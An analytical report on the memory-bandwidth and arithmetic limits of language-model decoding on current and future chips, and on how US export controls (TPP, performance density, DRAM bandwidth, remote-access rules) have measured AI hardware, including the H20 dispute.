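Davies and colleagues at Nvidia built LIMINAL, the model behind these calculations, to find the limits of decode on present and future hardware. They applied it to Llama-3-70B, Llama-3-405B and DeepSeek-V3, with contexts of up to 128K tokens, and increased the batch size until memory was full. They compared five kinds of memory, with at most 128 chips sharing a layer. The ridge points in the table follow from the study's figures for each chip.

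| Memory | Bandwidth per chip | Capacity per chip | Ridge point (operations per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3 | 4 TB/s | 96 GB | 562 |
| HBM4 | 18 TB/s | 192 GB | 125 |
| DRAM stacked on the processor | 30 TB/s | 36 GB | 75 |
| SRAM on the processor | 117 TB/s | 0.5 GB | 10 |
| SRAM on a wafer-sized chip | 2,250 TB/s | 11 GB | 12.5 |

To isolate the effect of bandwidth, they varied it from 4 to 120 TB/s on 128 chips with an exchange delay of 0.2 microseconds. Doubling or quadrupling it gave large gains in per-stream speed, and further increases gave much smaller ones. By the formula, going from 4 to 16 TB/s makes Llama-3-405B 3.1 times as fast, and going from 16 to 120 TB/s makes it only another 2.6 times as fast.

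They then varied the delay from 0.2 to 10 microseconds. With HBM3, 128 chips with slow exchanges still beat eight chips with fast ones. Cutting the delay below 2.5 microseconds raised speeds substantially, especially with faster memory. A regulator who relies on delay to limit a stream should therefore expect it to matter most on the fastest future chips.

Memory capacity determined total output. Eight HBM3 chips can serve 12 users of Llama-3-405B at 128K tokens of context, producing 519 tokens per second in total. With 128 chips, the total is about 16,000, or 31 times as much from 16 times as many chips. The increase is more than proportional because the larger system stores the weights only once and uses the rest of its memory for caches.

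Arithmetic throughput rarely limited decode speed. With small batches, decode used at most 1% of the matrix units' capacity on both DRAM and SRAM chips. The exceptions were at the largest batches that fit in memory, where DeepSeek-V3 with short contexts reached the arithmetic limit on all three DRAM designs. Longer contexts made arithmetic less of a limit.

Like the roofline, LIMINAL gives upper bounds on speed. For one matrix multiplication from Llama-3-405B on an H100, LIMINAL predicted 146 microseconds, but the measured time was 736 microseconds. Davies and colleagues attribute much of the gap to software. A more detailed simulation of an unnamed commercial chip predicted speeds 44% to 64% of LIMINAL's for the three language models. The study leaves out prefill.

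### Chips that keep the weights in SRAM

Processor caches are made of SRAM, and a few companies build chips with enough of it to hold model weights permanently. These chips read the weights from SRAM at tens or thousands of terabytes per second, so DRAM bandwidth does not limit those reads.

Two companies dominate this market in 2026. Groq designed a chip called the LPU, and in December 2025 Nvidia licensed the technology and hired most of the company's engineers. NVIDIA (2026) announced on August 24 that Groq 3 LPX, a rack of the newest version, was in full production. *Nvidia begins production of Groq AI racks after $20B purchase* (Avcıoğlu, 2026) reports that the first racks should start operating at the cloud company Nebius later in the year. Cerebras makes processors the size of a silicon wafer. *Cerebras launches new server chip, system designed to speed AI chatbots* (Reuters, 2026)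 reports that its newest system, the CS-4, is available in the third quarter.

| System | On-chip memory | Bandwidth of that memory | Reported speed for one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq LPU, first generation | 0.23 GB per chip | 80 TB/s per chip | About 300 tokens/s (Llama, 70 billion weights) |
| Groq 3 LPX | 0.5 GB per chip, 128 GB per rack | 40,000 TB/s per rack | 3,431 tokens/s (Gemma 4, 31 billion) |
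| Cerebras CS-4 | 44 GB per wafer, 132 GB per rack | 43,200 TB/s per wafer | Over 4,400 tokens/s (GPT-OSS, 120 billion) |

These speeds come from different models and tests. The CS-4 speed is Cerebras's own figure (Cerebras, 2026). The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured the LPX with a 100,000-token context, and the next-fastest public service reached 870 tokens per second. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), the comparison favors the LPX because it handled one request at a time on a private system, while the others served many customers. Even so, these systems' single-user speeds are several times higher than any GPU result reported so far.

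SRAM's weakness is its low capacity, so large models need many chips. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* reports that the first-generation LPU needed about 576 chips in nine racks to serve the 70-billion-weight Llama. *RPU* (2026) puts the equivalent for Cerebras at four wafers. For DeepSeek-R1 at 4 bits, *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* estimates 1,700 first-generation LPUs or nine wafers. It would take 800 of the newer LPUs, a little over three racks, before adding any cache. Nvidia's benchmark used a model that fits in a quarter of a rack, and Tom's Hardware notes that the company did not address the largest mixture-of-experts models.

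Prefill has been another weakness. *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* (2026) compared a rack of Groq chips with an A100 on a 7-billion-weight Llama model. The Groq rack's delay per token was low and steady in decode, but prefill was slow because its software processed the prompt one token at a time.

Vendors now sell SRAM chips mainly for decode and leave prefill to other processors. Nvidia pairs the LPX with its Rubin GPUs, and Cerebras has agreed to pair its wafers with AMD's GPUs. Nvidia has also shown an arrangement in which the GPU keeps the KV cache and computes attention, while the LPUs compute only the feed-forward layers. A cap on DRAM bandwidth would then slow attention, especially at long contexts, but would not slow reading the feed-forward weights.

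An arithmetic cap might limit inference on these chips more effectively than on GPUs, because these chips have such low ridge points. The LPX rack performs 315,000 TFLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, or about 8 operations per byte read from memory. A 6.7-fold cut would lower that to 1.2, below the 2 operations per byte that a single stream requires with 8-bit weights.

How much the stream would slow depends on how the software divides the model. If all 256 chips worked on every layer together, they would read Gemma's 31 GB in 0.8 microseconds. Other delays would then take up nearly all of the benchmark's 291 microseconds per token, and the cut would make no noticeable difference. If the chips worked strictly one after another, reading the weights would take about 200 microseconds and the arithmetic 50. The cut would raise the arithmetic to about 340 microseconds and lengthen the time per token by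 roughly half. A tester would need to measure such a system to determine the actual slowdown.

Ma and Patterson judged in January 2026 that designs using only SRAM are insufficient, since language models soon outgrew them and both Groq and Cerebras had to add external DRAM. This still seems right for SRAM chips working alone, but it would be a weak reason to exclude them when estimating a limit on inference speed. The companion article on Cerebras in Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that the company's chips already serve the "Ultrafast" version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so limited capacity has not kept them from running commercial models. A wafer has no spare area for more SRAM, and Cerebras plans to stack DRAM on top of it two generations from now.

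### Flash and stacked memory

Ma and Patterson summarize in a table which resources limit decode as models change.

| Model or method | Memory capacity | Memory bandwidth | Delay between chips | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decode | | Yes | Yes | |
| Mixture of experts | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| Reasoning, long contexts, retrieval, or images and sound | Yes | Yes | Possibly | |
| Diffusion | | | | Yes |

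"Possibly" means that delay becomes a problem if the operator has to use more chips to get enough memory. The table is based on expert judgment, not measurement, but it is consistent with LIMINAL's result that arithmetic rarely limits decode.

To relieve these limits, they propose **high-bandwidth flash**, among other new kinds of memory. It would stack flash chips, the storage in phones and solid-state drives, the way HBM stacks DRAM. They roughly estimate that one stack would match an HBM4 stack's read bandwidth of 1,638 GB/s and hold 512 GB instead of 48 GB. Two stacks could hold DeepSeek-V3 at 8 bits. But each read would take microseconds instead of tens of nanoseconds, and flash wears out after repeated writing, so it would suit the fixed weights but not the KV cache. A rule that capped only DRAM bandwidth would not cover reading weights from flash, just as it does not cover reading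 them from SRAM.

Stacked designs would place DRAM directly above or below the processor, with thousands of short vertical connections. Custom versions could exceed HBM's bandwidth, and LIMINAL assumes 30 TB/s for one. Heat is harder to remove from a stack, so Ma and Patterson suggest running its arithmetic units at a low clock speed, which is acceptable for decode. They also favor small processors on separate dies close to the memory, with two to five times the usual bandwidth per watt. Processors inside the memory dies could provide even more bandwidth per watt, but software would have to split the model into pieces of 32 to 64 megabytes.

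A stacked chip of this kind could comply with a strict cap on arithmetic throughput and still decode faster than an H100. With 30 TB/s of memory bandwidth, it could read the 16-bit weights of Llama-3.1-8B in 0.54 milliseconds, compared with 4.8 milliseconds on the H100. An arithmetic rate equal to the H20's would be enough to keep up with these reads when serving one user.

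## How US export rules have counted arithmetic and bandwidth

US export controls are the most developed attempt so far to write chip specifications into law. Since October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, has used arithmetic rate, link speed, die area and memory bandwidth to decide which AI chips need a license for sale to China. These rules limit only what a company may sell, so a buyer can run a legally exported chip at full speed. But anyone drafting a limit on inference speed also has to choose parameters and define them so that chipmakers cannot easily design around them.

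### Arithmetic and link speed in 2022

The October 2022 rule added an entry for advanced chips, numbered 3A090, to the US list of controlled goods. The entry covered chips that met two conditions. A chip's arithmetic rate in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, had to be at least 4,800, and its connections to other chips had to carry at least 600 GB/s in total. The rule excluded connections to volatile memory, which includes HBM, so memory bandwidth did not count.

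Because the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, a manufacturer could avoid it by lowering either number. Nvidia's A100 barely met both, with a score of 4,992 and links of 600 GB/s. For China, Nvidia made the A800, a version with links of 400 GB/s, and later modified the H100 in the same way to make the H800. Somala cites the H800 as proof that the thresholds were too narrow. The A800 and H800 kept their full arithmetic rate and memory bandwidth, so the slower links hardly affected single-stream decode.

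The entry also covered chips "programmable to have" the listed link speed, so a manufacturer could not comply by using a setting that the buyer might reverse, such as a firmware throttle. A law that relied on such a throttle would have to specify how hard it must be to remove.

### TPP and performance density

A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the test. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) reports that BIS presented the changes as closing loopholes. BIS dropped link speed from the test and kept the arithmetic measure, now named total processing performance (TPP):

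TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

The factor of 2 counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as separate operations. The exporter uses the chip's theoretical peak rate without sparsity, in whichever number format gives the highest TPP. For the H100, 8-bit arithmetic gives 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, and 16-bit arithmetic gives almost the same result. The definition of TPP therefore specifies the number format and the treatment of sparsity, which a FLOP/s figure alone does not, and a throttle rule could adopt it unchanged.

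TPP has serious shortcomings as a measure of inference speed. It doesn't include memory bandwidth, so the H100 and the H200 have the same TPP, although the H200 has 43% more bandwidth. It also doesn't reflect how much of its peak rate a chip can sustain. DeepSeek's H800s lost about an eighth of their peak arithmetic rate when they lowered their clocks under load, but their TPP was unchanged. Weighting by bit length can also mislead. A B200 performs twice as many operations per second in 4-bit arithmetic as in 8-bit, so its TPP is the same in both, but switching to 4-bit numbers more than doubled performance in SemiAnalysis' test of GLM-5.

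The 2023 rule added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the processor die in square millimeters. Without it, a buyer could replace one controlled chip with several smaller ones that each stayed under the TPP limit. BIS combined the two measures in four tests, and a data-center chip that meets any of them is controlled.

| Level of control | TPP | Performance density |
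|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Stricter | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lighter | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Lighter | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

The H20 falls just below all four. Its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368, which is 1.3% under 2,400. It uses the same 814 mm² die as the H100 with many cores disabled, but the disabled cores still count as die area, so its density is 2.9, under the limit of 3.2. On a die smaller than 740 mm², the same arithmetic rate would have made the chip subject to the lighter controls.

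The next table applies both rules to Nvidia's chips.

| Chip | TPP | Links (GB/s) | Performance density | Controlled in 2022 | Controlled in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

After the rule stopped counting link speed, Nvidia restored it in full on the H20 and gave the chip faster memory than the H100's. Each time, the company reduced the parameter in the rule as much as the rule required and kept the others high. A manufacturer subject to a throttle rule would have the same incentive, so a parameter the rule omits may well increase after the rule takes effect.

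### Memory bandwidth enters the rules

The controls first covered memory bandwidth as a property of memory chips sold separately. According to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was among the goods brought under control by BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which took effect in December 2024. The control applies to memory with a bandwidth of more than 2 GB/s per square millimeter of the stack. An HBM3 stack delivers about 800 GB/s from roughly 110 mm², which is more than three times the threshold. But the control does not apply to HBM that a manufacturer has already mounted beside a processor, so a Chinese company that could not import the memory separately could still import it as part of an H20.

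On April 9, 2025, the US government began requiring Nvidia to get a license to export the H20 to China, according to a company securities filing (Nvidia, 2025). The requirement also covered any other chip achieving the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". This wording does not include arithmetic. Fortune (2025) reported that the controls also applied to AMD's MI308 and equivalent chips.

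The new requirement covered the parameter that the earlier tests had missed, but its wording would be hard to apply to a throttle. A throttle has to apply a number automatically, whereas an exporter can ask BIS about a borderline chip before shipping it. The requirement defines the limit by reference to the H20, which Nvidia sold in versions with 4.0 and 4.8 TB/s of memory bandwidth. It also uses the phrase "combination thereof" without specifying how much memory bandwidth a designer would have to give up in exchange for faster links.

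According to RTHK's *Nvidia set back by new US ban on H20 chip* (2025), officials were concerned that buyers might use the chips in Chinese supercomputers, so the official reason also had little to do with inference. Nvidia at first expected the decision to cost it $5.5 billion, but its results for the quarter put the charge at $4.5 billion, mostly for inventory and purchase commitments (Nvidia, 2025). It reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion, about a tenth of its revenue.

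The restriction lasted about three months. In July, the Trump administration signaled that it might allow H20 sales as part of a trade truce with China (Fortune, 2025). The change concerned which licenses officials would grant and included no new technical threshold.

### The dispute over the H20

Somala argued for restricting the H20 while Nvidia could still export it freely. He said the controls targeted training and didn't account for inference, which increasingly determines how fast AI advances. Reasoning models need more inference because they produce long chains of text before they answer, and agents need more because they run continuously. Automated researchers would need inference to think and training compute to run their experiments, so a country with more inference capacity could try more ideas in parallel. Since inference depends more on memory than on arithmetic, a threshold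 based on arithmetic and link speed can miss chips that are good at inference.

He also argues for acting early, because chips that China bought before a ban would remain useful for years. By his figures, GPU arithmetic rates have grown about threefold every two years, but memory bandwidth has grown only 1.6-fold. An older chip therefore falls behind more slowly in inference than in training, and might still deliver 60% to 70% of the current generation's performance.

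Defenders of the sales argued mainly about markets. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in May 2025 that China would have AI with or without American chips, and that keeping US companies out would strengthen their Chinese competitors. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, defended the July reversal by saying that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that selling it would keep Chinese developers on American technology. When BIS later eased the rules for the more powerful H200, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, similarly argued in a statement from BIS (2026) that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

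The two sides disagreed partly because one ranked the chip by arithmetic rate and the other by memory bandwidth. Measurements of real services don't fully support either ranking, since the H20 did well with a single user but poorly on busy servers running DeepSeek's models. Somala notes that latent attention makes arithmetic more important at short and medium context lengths, which weakens his claim that the H20 is the better inference chip. Even so, a million H20s would add a lot of capacity.

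One of Somala's calculations is less convincing. He suggests that with one-fifteenth as much hardware as the United States, China could run nearly twice as much inference if its software were 30 times as efficient. That would require American companies to ignore methods that DeepSeek has published.

According to Somala, Huawei planned to make about 400,000 of its two main AI chips in 2025, while Nvidia had made more than a million H20s the year before. Huawei could not have replaced the H20 quickly, so a lasting ban would have reduced China's inference capacity for some time. It would also have guaranteed Huawei buyers for every chip it could make, the outcome Huang warned about. Technical measurements are not enough to determine which effect matters more.

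### Limits on TPP and DRAM bandwidth together

The January 2026 rule was the first to set a published limit on a chip's memory bandwidth. On December 8, 2025, President Trump had announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell the H200 and the MI325X to China in exchange for a 25% fee (JD Supra, 2026). BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect. BIS had previously presumed that it would deny a license, but it now considers applications case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Exporters must also meet other conditions, such as showing that US customers will not have to wait for their orders.

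The table shows where five chips fall under the rules. The last column gives the roofline limit for one user of Llama-3.1-8B, with 16-bit weights and a context of 2,048 tokens.

| Chip | TPP | DRAM bandwidth (GB/s) | Under both limits | Maximum tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes | 245 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Yes | 205 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes | 294 |
| MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes | 367 |
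| B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No | 490 |

Chips have to be below both limits, as they would under a joint cap on arithmetic and bandwidth, so a manufacturer can no longer make a chip qualify by reducing one parameter and raising the other without bound. But BIS evidently set the numbers to admit particular products. The MI325X is less than 1% under the TPP limit, and the B200 far exceeds both limits. The limits separate one generation of chips from the next. They were not meant to produce any particular inference speed, and a chip just under the bandwidth limit could generate up to 398 tokens per second for the user in the table, almost twice as many as an H100.

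The rule also made the argument about the H20 largely moot. The H200 has 6.7 times the H20's arithmetic rate and at least as much memory bandwidth, so a government willing to license the H200 has little reason to refuse the H20 on either measure.

The same week, Trump imposed a 25% tariff, with exemptions for most domestic uses, on imported chips in either of two ranges of TPP and DRAM bandwidth (Mondaq, 2026). The lower range, which includes the H200, covers a TPP of 14,000 to 17,500 with bandwidth of 4,500 to 5,000 GB/s. The upper range, which includes the MI325X, covers a TPP of 20,800 to 21,100 with bandwidth of 5,800 to 6,200 GB/s. The H100 has the same TPP as the H200, but the tariff doesn't cover it because its bandwidth is lower.

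### What counts as DRAM bandwidth

BIS defines total DRAM bandwidth as the combined bandwidth between the chip and all its DRAM, whether the memory is in the same package, as HBM is, or elsewhere on the circuit board. If the chip reaches some DRAM through its links to other devices, the exporter may count that traffic as interconnect bandwidth instead. The exporter must include all other DRAM traffic in the DRAM total.

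The rule requires exporters to report interconnect bandwidth but sets no maximum for it, so some memory bandwidth can still go unlimited. Present links would add little. An H200's NVLink connections carry 900 GB/s in both directions combined, or 450 GB/s of incoming data, equal to 9% of the bandwidth of the chip's own memory. A future chip with much faster links could read its weights from a separate bank of DRAM and avoid most of the limit on memory bandwidth.

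The definition of DRAM bandwidth excludes all other kinds of memory. Groq's first-generation LPU has a TPP of about 6,000 and reads its SRAM at 12 times the DRAM bandwidth limit, but its DRAM bandwidth is zero. A throttle rule that used the same definition would also exclude SRAM bandwidth.

### Testing before export

Under the January rule, an independent laboratory must check every shipment before it leaves the United States, though it may test a sample of the chips. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the transaction. It confirms that TPP, DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and in-package memory capacity are at or below the values in the license application. The exporter must also report the chip's peak power and explain any change in its specifications since launch.

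A throttle rule could copy this part of the export rules most easily, with two changes. The laboratory verifies specifications, so it doesn't need to run a language model, whereas a tester of a throttle needs to know how much each workload slows. BIS also doesn't prescribe how to measure, and a chip may test below its limit only because the test program was inefficient. Liu's H20s reached 81% of their rated memory bandwidth, and an unthrottled H200 at the same percentage would measure 3,900 GB/s instead of 4,800. A laboratory therefore has to time the chip and also inspect its hardware, including the memory clock and the width of the memory connection.

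An export test also happens only once. One test is enough for the H20 because the buyer cannot restore cores that Nvidia has permanently disabled. If a chip is instead limited by a throttle that firmware can change, it needs further checks for as long as it is in use.

### Access to computing power, counted in TPP

The latest rule comes closer to regulating how chips are used. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in effect since November 19, deals with Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. An exporter needs a license to supply controlled chips to any data center outside the United States if it knows the center will give such a company access to significant computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, at one data center or across several linked ones.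 The rule also applies to companies from Macau and from any country under a US arms embargo.

A data center that begins to provide this much access after the sale needs authorization for the new use, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. The rule regulates who may use the chips and how many, but not their speed. The threshold corresponds to 7.5 × 10¹⁷ 16-bit operations per second, three quarters of the level at which Aguirre would require reporting. Davies and colleagues calculated that 128 chips could run Llama-3-405B at 776 tokens per second for one user. A company could rent several groups of that size and stay under the threshold.

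Counting only TPP also treats clusters with very different memory bandwidth and capacity as equal. The Vanguard USA (2026) cites an estimate that the threshold equals about 750 chips, whether H100s or H200s. For the table, the threshold of 12,000,000 is divided by each chip's TPP to get the number of chips, which is then multiplied by the chip's memory bandwidth and capacity. The memory figures for Groq's newest chip are for on-chip SRAM.

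| Chip | Number of chips | Combined memory bandwidth | Combined memory capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 758 | 2.5 PB/s | 61 TB |
| H200 | 758 | 3.6 PB/s | 107 TB |
| H20 (96 GB) | 5,068 | 20.3 PB/s | 487 TB |
| Groq 3 LPU | 1,219 | 190 PB/s | 0.6 TB |

For the same TPP, the H20s have eight times the memory bandwidth of the H100s, so they could produce eight times as many tokens in work limited entirely by that bandwidth. On busy servers the advantage would be much smaller. At the decode rates that Zhang and colleagues measured on H20s and LMSYS measured on H100s, the H20s would generate 3.6 million tokens per second and the H100s 2.1 million, a ratio of 1.7. The tests differed in several ways, so this is only a rough check on the eightfold figure. The Groq chips have by far the most bandwidth but too little memory for many large models.

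BIS says the rule should keep data centers from reaching a level of computing power suitable for "training or running" advanced models. TPP is a reasonable unit for training, which uses arithmetic heavily, but it is much less precise for running models. The threshold is still low enough that ChinaTalk expects it to catch large inference deployments as well as training clusters. ChinaTalk is less certain about enforcement.

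Inference is also easier than training to divide among data centers. Data centers count as linked if their operators network them to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. A large training run needs such connections, but separate conversations can be handled without them. Under this definition, a company could rent 700 H100s at each of several unconnected sites and serve different users from each.

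### Whether the remote-access rule covers the H20

The comparison with H20s may understate the gap, because the rule probably does not cover that chip. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule applies to chips and computers under entries 3A090 and 4A090, but not to HBM sold separately. The H20 falls under neither entry, because its TPP and performance density are both below the October 2023 thresholds. A foreign data center that bought only H20s would then need no license under this rule, even if it bought far more than 5,068.

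The April 2025 requirement does not close the gap. It required a license to export the H20 to China, other embargoed countries and companies based in any of them, but did not change the 3A090 thresholds on which the new rule depends. It does not cover a Malaysian-owned data center in Malaysia, no matter who rents the chips.

BIS can still extend the rule to the H20 without amending it. According to National Law Review, the agency may notify a company that particular items pose an unacceptable risk and require a license for them, much as it did with Nvidia in April 2025. Until BIS does so, a foreign operator that wants to rent inference capacity to Chinese companies has a reason to choose chips with little arithmetic throughput and fast memory.
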